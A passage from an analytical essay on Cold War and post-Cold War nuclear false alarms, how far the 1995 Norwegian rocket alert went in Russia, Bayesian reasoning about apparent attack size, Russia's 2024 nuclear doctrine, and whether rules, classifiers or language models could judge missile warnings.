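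This reasoning rules out an attack on Moscow but not the blinding scenario, in which the missile would fly north. Russian accounts disagree on this point. One from 2018 reports that the military dismissed the danger because a missile that was not approaching Russia could not blind its radars. If Forden and his co-authors are right about the scenario, the officers needed to see the rocket pass through the corridor without exploding. That would explain later reports that they tracked it for about ten minutes, until it was near its highest point.

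A blinding shot makes sense only if a larger attack follows, so the blinding scenario could also be tested by looking for that attack. Radars would detect ICBMs about halfway through their half-hour flight, and the explosions would have to come before then. If a Trident needed five minutes to reach the right height, the ICBMs would have had to leave their silos up to ten minutes before the Trident was launched, and the Oko satellites should have detected them.

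Forden is fairly confident that Yeltsin's display showed no massive attack, because the satellites still covered the American missile fields around the clock. He and his co-authors argue that a missile fired to blind the Russians, with no ICBMs following it, would have puzzled them, and that they must have concluded it was probably not the start of a coordinated attack. The argument is strong on what the satellites could detect, but no Russian official has confirmed that anyone used their data this way.

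Russia's satellites could not rule out an attack with submarine-launched Trident missiles, because they did not cover the oceans. For this reason, Postol is much more pessimistic than Forden and writes that Russia "had no way to know" whether it was under attack. They disagree mostly about which weapons would have followed the rocket. Russian officers had good evidence that no ICBMs were coming, but very little evidence about launches from submarines in the Atlantic or the Pacific.

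### From the radar to the briefcase

The alert passed from the radar to an early-warning centre near Moscow and then, by most accounts, to the General Staff and the president. Bruce Blair believed that the radar operators had never seen a scientific rocket with these characteristics and "passed the buck". FAS describes a duty general who received the alert on a terminal named Krokus and decided to send it to the highest level. In Sokov's account, the system activated automatically all the way up. It is therefore unclear whether a person chose to alert the leadership or the system did so automatically.

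Three people had a nuclear briefcase, or Cheget: President Boris Yeltsin, Defence Minister Pavel Grachev and Mikhail Kolesnikov, the chief of the General Staff. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation writes that each man received his briefcase during the alert. The evidence gets weaker with each step of the alert.

| Time (GMT) | Reported event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January, about 06:24 | Launch from Andøya | Undisputed |
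| Within minutes | Radar detection and an alarm | Detection undisputed; alarm very likely, according to Podvig |
| Within minutes | The alert reaches a command centre in Moscow | Later testimony |
| Within minutes | The briefcases are activated | Yeltsin's statement and later writers; disputed |
| Up to about 06:34 | Officers track the rocket, then end the alert | Later reports |
| Afternoon, until 14:52 | The news agency Interfax reports that Russia shot down a missile, then withdraws the story | News reports |
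| 26 January | Yeltsin announces that he used his briefcase | His own words |

Interfax, citing a Defence Ministry source, reported that Russia had shot down the rocket, although Russia had no missile defences in the region that could have done so. The agency corrected the story about an hour later, according to *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (McKevitt, 2026). The report came out long after the rocket had landed, so the public alarm and the military alert happened at different times of day.

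Yeltsin's announcement is the main evidence that the alert reached him. He said that he had used his "black" briefcase for the first time, that he had contacted the defence minister and generals at once, and that "we tracked the path of this rocket from beginning to end". He can hardly have watched the beginning live, since the radar had to detect the rocket and officers had to pass on the alert first. He may have been exaggerating, or describing a recording he was shown afterwards.

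Podvig thinks something like this happened. None of the knowledgeable and disinterested sources he consulted confirmed that the briefcases were activated on 25 January, and he cites some evidence that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the next day. His source for the demonstration is a 2014 message from Blair, the best-known advocate of the alarming account.

The article Podvig wrote with Forden and Postol in 2000 treats Yeltsin's part in assessing the alarm as known. In 2020, however, Podvig told Russia Matters that the alarm had probably stopped at the command centre of the early-warning army.

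Yeltsin had a reason to embellish. The war in Chechnya had damaged Russia's reputation as a military power, and the newspaper Kommersant suggested within two days that he had mentioned the briefcase to remind the West of Russia's nuclear weapons. The officers who ran the warning system also had a motive. According to Izvestia's sources, they were resisting a plan to put missile defence under the Strategic Missile Forces, and the incident let them show Yeltsin how useful they were. These motives make the story less reliable without proving it false.

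### How close Russia came to a launch

Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, gave the fullest version of the alarming interpretation in *bruce blair*, an interview for the American television series Frontline. He said Russian command posts had ten minutes to detect an attack, assess it and decide whether to retaliate. On 25 January, confusion lasted for perhaps eight of those minutes. He thought Russia relied on launch on warning more than ever because it could no longer afford to keep many submarines at sea or mobile missiles in the forests. Most of its weapons sat in silos, garages and ports, where an attack could destroy them.

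He gave a more restrained account of what the forces did. He said that they received orders to increase their readiness, but that the mobile missiles stayed in their garages and nobody loaded warheads onto bombers. He inferred that the leaders were not convinced of the threat. He thought there was "definitely a risk" of a mistaken launch, though he could not say how large, and that the calm political situation had reduced it. Postol likewise thinks a similar event would be more dangerous during a crisis.

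Other Western writers went further. David Hoffman wrote in the Washington Post in 1998 that these "may have been some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age" and that alert levels rose throughout the Russian strategic forces. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, stated outright that it was the single most dangerous moment. Joseph Cirincione, an American writer on nuclear policy, said in 2013 that he believed Yeltsin's senior officers had advised him to launch. None of the Russian accounts that Russia Matters collected supports Cirincione's claim. In the closest one, from 2018, Yeltsin is offered the option of retaliating and takes his time.

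Sokov accepted that the alert had reached the briefcase but thought it had mattered little. In his account, officers assessed the situation within minutes and the alert reportedly never reached the crews at the missile bases. This is consistent with Blair's account of orders to the strategic forces if those orders went no further than headquarters. James Woolsey, who had just left office as CIA director when the rocket flew, testified in 1996 that there had been less than a full strategic alert. The Nuclear Museum quotes him as calling it "a greater degree of strategic inquisitiveness". Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a research institute of the Russian Defence Ministry, told Hoffman that he saw no danger at all, though a defence official was unlikely to want to say otherwise.

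Podvig's argument does not depend on whether Yeltsin opened his briefcase. Even if he did, he and the generals could have sent only the preliminary command, not a launch order. There is no report that they sent the preliminary command. Blair also denied that the briefcase was a launch button, saying that the president's code gave permission and the General Staff held the codes that the crews needed.

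The Soviet warning system sorted alarms by size, into categories such as "a single target", "a group of targets" and "a massive launch". Podvig also writes that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated even for one nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have thought it an accident. The procedure thus left room to judge whether an attack was plausible, and in 1995 this judgement favoured restraint. The same judgement would have protected Russia less well against a real blinding shot, in which a single missile precedes a massive launch.

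An earlier Soviet alarm supports his view. On 13 January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. Nobody had started the procedure for a retaliatory launch, although the apparent attack was closer to landing than anything in 1995.

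Podvig and Blair therefore disagree mainly about whether Russia would have launched before a nuclear weapon exploded. Blair thought it might have. Podvig thinks it would not have, and he thinks the same of the Soviet Union in 1983. Podvig has described the procedure in more detail, but his evidence is mostly about the Soviet period, and Blair argued that conditions had changed by 1995. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has explicitly allowed nuclear use when there is reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig replies that this declaration may only be meant to leave an attacker uncertain.

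On the available evidence, a Russian nuclear launch on 25 January was very unlikely. The political situation was calm, the satellites showed no ICBMs, and nobody has described an irreversible step. It is less clear whether Yeltsin took part at all. The General Staff's communication logs for 25 and 26 January would show when the briefcases were connected, and its messages to the missile forces would show whether readiness rose. American records of intercepted Russian communications, if they exist, might also show whether readiness rose, without Russian help. Only the launch procedures in force in 1995 could show whether the General Staff would have acted before an explosion.

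Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer of the Oslo Nuclear Project has collected documents from Norwegian archives on how Norway handled the incident, including its shock at the report that Russia had shot down a missile. The documents can show what Moscow told Oslo, but probably not what happened inside the Russian command.

### Launch notices and the joint warning centre

Norway changed its notification procedures after the incident, according to Podvig. It planned to launch a similar rocket in January 1998, and Sokov considered the risk in an October 1997 memo for PONARS Eurasia, *Could Norway Trigger a Nuclear War?* Some people feared that Russia had a "dead hand" that would fire missiles automatically on warning of an attack. Sokov argued that the events of 1995 showed Russia had no such system, so Norway could safely launch the rocket.

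His argument counts against a machine triggered by warning alone, but it does not rule out one that also needs nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, because neither occurred in 1995. Those are the conditions for using Perimeter.

Sokov also proposed international rules for certain civilian launches. Launch notices are most useful when they are specific. The letter of December 1994 covered seven hours a day for almost four weeks, so many unrelated launches could have fallen within it. A radar crew can check a rocket against a notice that gives the hour, launch point and expected track. An attacker could in theory hide a missile behind such a notice, but the missile would have to follow the announced path, and officers would already be watching.

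The United States and Russia also considered sharing warning data. At their Moscow summit in September 1998, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced plans that led to a proposed Joint Data Exchange Center. As Forden and colleagues describe the early plans, American and Russian officers would sit in one room in Moscow, each with their own country's warning displays, and could see each other's screens. The two countries ran a temporary version over the New Year's weekend of 2000, when they feared that computers would mishandle the date, but the permanent centre never opened.

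By then Russia needed the reassurance more than it had in 1995. Most of the Oko satellites had failed or were drifting out of their orbits, and the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that the system could work for no more than 17 hours a day. It also found that Russia had seven finished satellites on the ground, which the United States could pay about $200 million to launch. Another proposal was to put video monitors at both countries' ICBM fields, an idea Forden and his co-authors drew from talks with Russian specialists. Neither the satellites nor the monitors would have revealed a launch from a submarine.

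Forden preferred measures of this kind to the joint centre because they would give Russia more confidence in its own information. He doubted that Russian officers would believe American data during an apparent American attack, since an attacker would have good reason to falsify it. American defence officials conceded to him that in 1995 the centre could only have helped by passing on the notice of the launch. But that might have prevented the alarm, because the notice had apparently been lost between the embassy in Oslo and the radar on the Kola Peninsula.

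## How much the size of an apparent attack reveals

The four false alarms showed between one and 2,020 missiles, so a large number on a display did not mean that an attack was real. Whether a small number was a good reason to disbelieve the display depends on how often false alarms show few missiles and how often a real attacker would launch only a few.

### The four alarms compared

| | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 | 26 September 1983 | 25 January 1995 |
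|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported size | More than 200 SLBMs, perhaps 1,400 missiles in all | 2, 200, 220 or 2,020, depending on the minute and the command post | One ICBM, then five | One rocket |
| Attack pattern | A first strike on command centres, bombers and silos | No logical sequence | All from one base | Like a Trident from the Norwegian Sea, but heading north |
| Corroboration | None: working satellites and radars detected nothing | None: satellites and radars detected nothing | None in the satellite images; too early for radar | Radar tracked a real rocket; satellites probably showed no ICBMs |
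| Political context | Worsening relations, no crisis | Poor relations after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, no crisis | Very tense | Calm |
| What settled it | Silent sensors | Silent sensors, supported by conflicting displays | Petrov's judgement of the size, the single base and the equipment; later, silent radars | Most probably the rocket's track |

The 1983 alarm was the only one rejected in large part because of the apparent attack's size. In 1979 the size suggested a real attack, because the display showed the kind of attack that American officers had trained for. In June 1980 conflicting counts revealed the fault, and in 1995 a single missile could have been either a research rocket or the start of an attack.

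The pattern of an apparent attack was useful more often than its size. The apparent missiles appeared in an impossible order in 1980, came from one base in 1983 and moved away from Russia in 1995. Only the 1979 simulation had a convincing pattern. A random fault can easily produce a large number of apparent missiles, but it is much less likely to produce a coherent attack. However, officers may need several minutes to judge a pattern because they have to watch the tracks develop.

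Political tension does not explain how far up the chain of command each alarm went. Chatham House studied both 1983 and 1995 partly to find out how much tension mattered. In the tense autumn of 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov dismissed a warning of five missiles, while in 1995, when relations were calm, the alert reached at least a command centre in Moscow. The two warnings also differed in other ways, above all because the 1995 rocket was real. Podvig argues that Soviet officers expected a nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war, so Petrov could find a sudden attack incredible even in 1983. An officer who received the same warning during a war between nuclear powers would not have had that reason for doubt.

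### Did silent satellites settle three of the alarms?

Forden claims that in every case except 1983, the decision not to respond came when satellites showed no signs of a massive attack. The claim fits November 1979 best, and the Union of Concerned Scientists also writes that leaders decided against retaliation when satellite data did not confirm the missiles. But Forden also mentions that the radars detected nothing either.

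In June 1980 officers concluded that the alarm was false because the satellites and radars showed no attack, but the alarm continued. Podvig's Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2023) reconstructed the sequence from declassified papers. If all of those papers are right, NORAD rejected the warning four times: in an early telephone call with SAC, with an "all clear" after three minutes, with an assessment of "false" after 15 and with a formal "no" after 29. The project criticises the officers for giving so much weight to random numbers when they had the sensor data.

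Forden's account of 1995 is inferred rather than documented. Even if he is right that the satellites showed no massive attack, no Russian official has confirmed that anyone based a decision on this. The officer quoted by Izvestia gave a different reason, the rocket's track.

Forden's wording also implies a judgement about size, because the absence of a massive attack shows that an alarm is false only if a real attack would have been massive. This did not matter in 1979 and 1980, when the satellites had detected no missiles at all. It mattered a great deal in 1995, because the attack that Russian officers feared could have begun with one missile from a submarine, which Oko could not detect. The lack of satellite detections therefore helped to show that two of the four alarms were false, in both cases together with a lack of radar detections, and may have helped with a third.

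### Bayes' rule

Silent sensors and an odd number of missiles are both evidence against an attack, but they are not equally strong. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how much each should change an officer's mind. In its odds form, it is:

odds of a real attack after an observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds before the observation come from the base rate, which compares how often real attacks and false alarms occur. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the attack is real, divided by its probability if the alarm is false. A ratio above 1 makes an attack more likely, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

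Some of the numbers in the following example come from the American record, and the rest are assumptions. Two of the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 were held after displays showed hundreds of missiles. The other two, over the Oregon alarm and the Soviet training launch of March 1980, concerned only a few missiles.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms that led to a threat assessment conference | 4 in 18 months, or 2.67 a year | Counted by Hart and Goldwater |
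| Share of these that showed hundreds of missiles | 2 of 4 | Counted |
| Chance of a real attack | 1 in 1,000 a year | Assumed |
| Share of real attacks that would look large | 90% | Assumed |
| Share of real attacks in which the sensors would stay silent | 1% | Assumed |
| Share of large false displays in which the sensors stay silent | 100% | Assumed; true of both cases |

Before anyone looks at the number of missiles, the odds that an attack is real are 0.001 to 2.67, or about 1 to 2,700. A display showing a large attack has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 (0.9 divided by 0.5), which raises the odds to about 1 to 1,500. One showing a small attack has a ratio of 0.2 (0.1 divided by 0.5), which lowers them to about 1 to 13,000. The large attack is nine times as likely to be real as the small one, but both are almost certainly false alarms.

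Silent sensors have a likelihood ratio of 0.01 divided by 1, so they cut the odds for the large display a hundredfold, to about 1 to 150,000. A small attack size cuts the odds only fivefold.

In a severe crisis the base rate would be different. Suppose that attacks became so likely that one would occur per year if the crisis lasted that long, which means a chance of about 2 per cent in any one week. If the other inputs stay the same, the results are:

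| What the officer knows | Odds of a real attack in peacetime | Probability of a real attack in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the alarm is serious enough for a conference | 1 to 2,700 | 27% |
| The display shows a small attack | 1 to 13,000 | 7% |
| The display shows a large attack | 1 to 1,500 | 40% |
| The display shows a large attack and the sensors are silent | 1 to 150,000 | 0.7% |

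In peacetime, a real attack is so unlikely that an officer could almost dismiss the alarm for that reason alone, whatever its size. In the crisis, if the officer relied on size, there would still be a 7 per cent chance that the attack was real even when the display showed only a few missiles. If other sensors detected nothing, the chance would fall below 1 per cent even when the display showed a large attack.

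Petrov's reasoning fits this scheme. Podvig lists three of his reasons: a sudden attack was unlikely, the new satellite system was known to raise false alarms, and a real attack would not consist of a few missiles. The first two concern the base rate, and only the third is a plausibility check. Organisations also build a base rate into their procedures. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project argues that people who assume an attack could come at any minute will design their checklists around that assumption, which will then dominate their judgement. SAC's rule of sending crews to their bombers on any indication of attack was an example.

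Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built a much fuller model of a related problem, the risk that American or Russian leaders would mistake a false alarm for an attack and start a war. They used fault trees, which show the combinations of failures that could lead to a disaster, and Poisson processes, which treat events as happening at random at a given average rate. Their model estimates the danger from false alarms, while the example here estimates the chance that an alarm is real.

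### How far the numbers can be trusted

The conclusion about silent sensors depends heavily on the assumed 1 per cent chance that they stay silent in a real attack. That chance could be higher, because an enemy might blind the satellites or jam the radars first. If the sensors stayed silent in one real attack out of five, the probability that a large display during the crisis was a real attack, despite the silent sensors, would be about 12 per cent instead of 0.7. The calculation also treats size and silence as independent evidence. Sensors are more likely to miss one missile than hundreds, so their silence is stronger evidence against a large attack than against a small one.

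The likelihood ratio of attack size depends on the kind of false alarm a system tends to produce. The American system's false alarms were as often large as small. Suppose instead that 95 per cent of a system's false alarms looked small, as might be true of satellites that register sunlight as missiles. A small report would then cut the odds of an attack almost tenfold, but a report of hundreds of missiles would raise them 18-fold, because the system would rarely produce one by mistake. When more of a system's false alarms look small, those alarms are easier to dismiss, but a large false alarm is more dangerous because it is more convincing.

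Four conferences are too few to show what share of American false alarms looked large. The count is also uncertain, since The Harvard Crimson reported five conferences, probably because it included 6 June 1980. With three large displays out of five, the peacetime odds for a large attack would be about 1 to 2,200 instead of 1 to 1,500. That difference hardly matters, but the error from chance could be much larger. At 95 per cent confidence, two large displays out of four are compatible with a true share between about 7 and 93 per cent. Depending on the true share, a large display could raise the odds of an attack 13-fold or not at all, and a small display could cut them to a ninth or raise them by half.

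The four alarms of 1979 to 1995 have a similar weakness as a test of human judgement. People correctly rejected all four, but officers who were right only half the time would get four in a row right one time in 16. None of the four was a real attack, so someone who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have had the same perfect record. The cases can show how an officer might recognise a false alarm, but not how often the same reasoning would lead him to dismiss a real attack.

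The four alarms are also not a random sample. They are well known because the displays were dramatic, or because a participant spoke to journalists. Podvig mentions lesser-known Soviet alarms, including one in March 1979, when the warning system processed the track of an American missile, used for calibration, as real. He adds that alarms reached the General Staff's command post with some regularity. Nobody outside Russia knows how many of those alarms appeared to show a large attack.

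### When a small attack could be real

The assumption that 90 per cent of real attacks would look large is a guess about what governments would do, and American policy gave Soviet officers some reason to doubt it. In January 1974 President Richard Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242, ordering planners to prepare limited nuclear options. These were meant to let a president respond to, for instance, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe by using a few weapons against selected targets. The attack had to look small so that the enemy would still have a reason to stop.

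An attack with five missiles from one base could have made sense under such a plan. But a limited strike would probably have followed weeks of crisis or fighting. There were no reports of either in September 1983, which was further evidence that Petrov's warning was false. His rule of thumb would have been much less reliable during a European war.

Mistaking a small attack for a false alarm might have done less harm than it first appears. A limited strike is meant to keep the enemy from retaliating with everything it has, and an enemy who dismisses the warning will at least not retaliate before the missiles land. The people at the target would lose any warning they might have had, but the country would keep nearly all its weapons. Podvig cites a Soviet document that assumed only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack and that these could still destroy 80 targets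 in the United States. A force planned on that basis could let a handful of warheads land before responding. The small size of an apparent attack is therefore often a better reason to wait than to believe the alarm is false.

A decapitation strike is the exception, because leaders who waited might not live to order retaliation. The Perimeter system reduced that danger. Podvig reports that in the 1980s Soviet officials discussed switching the system to an automatic mode in a period of threat and telling the adversary that they had done so. The idea did not win enough support among the leadership, and the system never operated that way.

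The size check also depends on who is attacking, so an officer needs to know the launch point to interpret the number of missiles. Three missiles from North Korea, for example, might be a large part of what it could fire at another continent. If 90 per cent of attacks by a country with few missiles would look small, and half of all false alarms do too, a small apparent attack has a likelihood ratio of 1.8. It would then be evidence for a real attack, as a large one was in the Soviet example.

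Finally, an attacker can choose the size of his attack. If he learns that the other side treats small attacks as false alarms, he has a reason to begin with a small one. If half of all real attacks looked small, size would no longer distinguish them from American false alarms. A fixed threshold in software would be easier to exploit than one officer's opinion. But a handful of warheads cannot destroy a thousand silos, so starting small would be useful mainly against leaders, command links or radars, with a larger attack to follow. The attacker would also be risking his country on a guess about how foreign officers would react.

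### Russia's doctrine of November 2024

Governments rarely publish the size of attack that would lead them to use nuclear weapons. The Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence*, which President Vladimir Putin approved on 19 November 2024, sets a condition on attack size, but only for some weapons.

Paragraph 19 lists five circumstances in which Russia might use nuclear weapons. One is receiving "reliable data" on a launch of ballistic missiles attacking Russia or its allies. The paragraph sets no minimum number for these missiles. Another circumstance covers aircraft, cruise missiles, drones, hypersonic craft and other aerial vehicles, but it requires reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off)", and the vehicles must have crossed the Russian border.

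The difference makes practical sense. Drones and cruise missiles were already crossing Russia's border during the war in Ukraine, so without the word "massive" any small raid would have met the condition. Ballistic missiles fly faster, so there is less time to count them. Hypersonic weapons are harder to classify because some launch on rockets like those used for ballistic missiles, and an early-warning satellite might not show which kind it had detected.

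Read literally, the doctrine would have covered Petrov's five ICBMs if the data had been reliable. The Norwegian rocket is less clear, because it was flying away from Russian territory. A real missile sent to blind Russia's radars might instead have met a separate condition, on actions against critical state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. That condition also has no minimum size.

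Russia's 2020 doctrine already contained the clause on ballistic missiles, and Podvig notes that the clause on massive air attack was new in 2024. The Hudson Institute read the 2020 version as confirming a policy of "launch under attack" on reliable information about incoming missiles, and thought it was partly meant to deter decapitation strikes. That would explain why the clause sets no minimum number of missiles, since a state that fears a small attack on its leaders would not want to promise restraint until an attack was large.

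But the five circumstances only "enable the possibility" of nuclear use, and the president makes the decision. One of the document's principles is to keep an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of nuclear use, which supports Podvig's suggestion that the vagueness is deliberate. He points out that neither clause requires the incoming weapons to be nuclear. Officers could still consider attack size when they decide whether data are "reliable", a term that the doctrine does not define. The Soviet warning system sorted its alarms by size, and if the Russian one still does, its procedures include a size check that the doctrine does not mention.

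### Close calls and survivors

The importance of officers judging an attack's size correctly depends partly on how close the false alarms came to causing a war. Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *"On The Brink"—Really?*, argues that writers have overstated the danger, and that no incident since the Second World War came close to nuclear war. The historian Francis Gavin (2020) similarly writes in *How Dangerous?* that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Podvig's account of the many steps between an alarm and a launch supports their view of 1983.

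Chatham House concludes that the world "has, indeed, been lucky", and that individuals often prevented disaster by disobeying protocol. The four alarms only weakly support the second claim. Petrov did report to his superiors, as the rules required, and the American officers mostly followed their procedures. Podvig gives a better example from the mid-1970s, when a malfunction sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one centre obeyed, and the others recognised the mistake and ignored the order. Kalanyos (2025), in *What Luck Has to Do With It*, goes further and credits luck with the fact that human history did not end decades ago, using the 1983 alarm as one of his cases. That case does not support so strong a claim if Podvig is right that others would probably have recognised the alarm as false and that nobody would have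 launched before an explosion.

A more serious objection to Tertrais is that historians can study only the cases that people survived. If a false alarm had led to an all-out nuclear war, there might be no archives recording it, so the absence of such a case is weak evidence about the risk. The objection is strongest for a war that would kill nearly everyone, because a smaller one would leave survivors to investigate the cause.

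Even without this problem, survival would be poor evidence of safety. If each of the four alarms had carried a 10 per cent risk of war, the chance of surviving all four would have been 66 per cent. At 1 per cent each, it would have been 96 per cent, only about 1.5 times as high. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Benoît Pelopidas warns that people who learn from such outcomes become overconfident that they can control nuclear crises.

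Secrecy also distorts the record. The political scientist Andrew Bennett describes the known close calls as biased and incomplete, because governments keep many records classified. He thinks a better list could help establish a lower bound on nuclear risk, since there were presumably more close calls than the public knows about. Podvig, who knows the Soviet material well, is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are public, although he concedes that hardly any documents about them are. A longer list would not by itself refute Tertrais, who disputes how close the incidents came to war, not how many there were.

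How far each alarm went is therefore a better test of Tertrais's case than the fact that nobody started a war. If false alarms often came within one step of a launch, some of those that didn't lead to war should have stopped at that step. None of the four is known to have done so. Nobody convened a missile attack conference in 1979 or 1980, and there is no report that Soviet or Russian leaders sent the preliminary command in 1983 or 1995. This is moderate evidence for Tertrais's view of false alarms in peacetime, but none of the four happened during a crisis like that of 1962. The evidence is firmer for the American cases, where the secret memoranda are now public, than for the other two.

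## Writing the plausibility check into software

In all four alarms, computers counted the missiles and people decided whether the count made sense. Software could also do part of the judging, in at least three ways. A fixed rule could mark every small attack as doubtful. A classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to sort inputs into groups, could compare the reported attack with simulated attacks and past false alarms. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text, could take the warning data as input and generate an argument for a verdict.

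Running these designs through the four alarms can only be a thought experiment, with results inferred from the historical record. Suppose the rule doubts any attack of fewer than 100 missiles, and the classifier has learned only from alarms before the one it judges. The language model dates from 2026 and receives everything that any officer on the same side could see. The probable verdicts are:

| Alarm | Fixed rule | Classifier | Language model |
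|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Plausible | Plausible, with high confidence | False, if it has the direct sensor feeds |
| June 1980 | Doubtful, then plausible 18 seconds later | False, if it follows the counts over time | False, because the counts conflict |
| September 1983 | Doubtful | Depends on whether its simulated attacks include small ones | False, but perhaps from memory of Petrov |
| January 1995 | Doubtful | Depends on whether its simulated attacks include a radar-blinding shot | A research rocket, if it has Norway's letter |

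### A fixed rule

The rule uses only the number of missiles on the display. In November 1979 the display showed more than 200, so the rule would have raised no doubt. In 1983 it would have marked the warning as doubtful from the first missile through the fifth, which matches Petrov's judgement. It would also have marked the warning of a single rocket in 1995 as doubtful. That would have been correct, but the rule would have treated a real missile sent to blind Russia's radars the same way.

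At SAC on 3 June 1980, the rule would have classed the first report, of two missiles, as doubtful. Eighteen seconds later the display showed 200, and the rule would have classed the attack as plausible before the klaxon sent crews to their bombers. Three days later, within seconds, it would have classed the 2,000 missiles shown at SAC as plausible, the six shown at the Pentagon as doubtful and the 2,020 shown at Fort Ritchie as plausible.

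A higher threshold would not have solved the problem. To mark a report of 2,020 ICBMs as doubtful, the rule would have needed a threshold above 2,020. The Soviet Union had declared 1,398 launchers, so the rule would also have marked an attack using all of them as doubtful. Programmers could instead add a ceiling and mark as doubtful any report of more missiles than the enemy owns. The ceiling would have caught the 2,020 ICBMs, if that number referred to missiles and not warheads. SAC's verdict on 3 June would then have gone from doubtful to plausible and back to doubtful in six minutes. The simulation of November 1979 would still have passed the check.

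### A classifier and its simulated attacks

Engineers train a classifier by showing it many labelled examples and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels as often as possible. Recorded false alarms can supply some of the examples, although there are few serious ones. Examples of nuclear missile attacks have to be simulated, because the only nuclear attacks in history, in 1945, came from bombers.

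The November 1979 display showed a simulated Soviet first strike. A classifier trained on similar scenarios would have identified it as a typical attack, and better training would have made it more confident in that error. Adding the 1979 display to the training data afterwards, with the label "false alarm", would not have helped much, because the data would then have contained nearly identical attacks with opposite labels, which the classifier could not have told apart by size or pattern.

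The classifier could tell a real attack from a false alarm if engineers also gave it the direct sensor feeds. But they would have to simulate what the sensors detect in a real attack, and in most simulations the satellites and radars presumably work. The classifier would learn that when the sensors detect nothing, the alarm is always false. The people who wrote the scenarios would still be guessing whether an enemy might blind the sensors first.

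Simulated data can also give a false idea of how common attacks are. If half of the training examples are attacks, an output of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1 that an attack is real, assuming half of all alarms are real. If the true odds before examining the details are about 1 to 2,700, the same evidence raises them to only 1 to 300. Engineers can easily correct for this, but they have to assume a base rate.

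They have much better data for the narrower question of whether a sensor has detected a missile. The US Space Force tracks more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event, as Sodders (2023) reports in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*. That leaves about five real events a month. A project called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning uses dozens of features of each track, such as its speed and altitude, to separate false tracks from real events. In a study of more than 100,000 tracks, the team found it could remove 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding any real event.

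The result is less certain than it sounds. If real events were as rare in the study as they are in daily work, only about 83 of the tracks were real. A program that misses up to 3.5 per cent of real events could plausibly get a perfect score on 83 of them. None of these events was a nuclear attack on the United States, so even a much larger study would give little evidence of how the software would perform in one.

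### Inputs unlike the training examples

A classifier assigns a category even when the input resembles nothing in its training data. The reflections of September 1983 were unusually bright, and a classifier trained on ordinary reflections could well have classified them as missiles, as Oko's software did.

A classifier that used only the reported attack as input, and not the light, might have done better. Five missiles from one base would have been unlike any of its simulated attacks if those had all been massive, but could have matched one if Soviet planners had included limited American strikes.

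In 1995, too, a classifier trained on Tridents and the smaller rockets usually launched from Andøya would probably have called the Black Brant XII a Trident. It would have treated the rocket's northward track as threatening if someone had simulated a radar-blinding shot for its training data, and as harmless otherwise.

In June 1980 a classifier's result would have depended largely on how much of the alarm it processed at once. A single message reporting 200 SLBMs looks like an attack, but not when it belongs to a series that goes from 2 to 200, then to nothing and then to 2,020, because real missiles do not disappear and come back as a different type. Engineers could have added the messages of 3 June to the training data, but the software trap that failed on 6 June shows that a few examples of a fault may be a poor guide to its next appearance.

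Engineers can program a classifier to measure how far an input lies from its training examples and flag it if it is unfamiliar. Such a notice would have been useful in 1983 and 1995, but it would not have appeared in 1979 because the false attack was familiar. The notice also would not prove an alarm false, since a real attack would differ from the simulations in ways that nobody can list in advance.

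### A language model with all the data

A language model can compare different kinds of reports without a set of labelled attacks, and it can give reasons for its verdict that an officer can check. In 1979 a model given only NORAD's display would have had little evidence that the warning was false, but with the direct sensor feeds it could have reported that no sensor had detected a launch. In June 1980 it could have listed the conflicting missile counts.

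The model could have helped most in 1995. With Norway's letter and the radar track, it could have matched the rocket to the announced launch within seconds. An officer with the letter could have done the same, so the model would have helped only if someone had connected it to the Russian embassy's mail as well as to the radar.

Giving an AI model political information may help less than one would expect. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, warns that AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context needed to decide whether a launch is a genuine threat. In September 1983, however, tense US-Soviet relations made an attack seem more plausible, and a model with that context might have rated the false warning as more credible than Petrov did.

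Language models also give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 151 invented policy scenarios. In about half of the scenarios, the model had to recommend how far a state should escalate a crisis, with options from no escalation to nuclear use. The researchers asked every question five times. The models gave the same answer all five times for 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent they chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others.

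Part of this variation came from the method, because the researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that makes the models' output vary. Their questions also had no correct answer, whereas a missile warning is either true or false, and answers may vary less when the data point clearly one way. Still, an officer would need to know whether a second run would have reversed the verdict. Running the model many times and taking the majority verdict would make the result steadier but would not remove an error that most runs shared.

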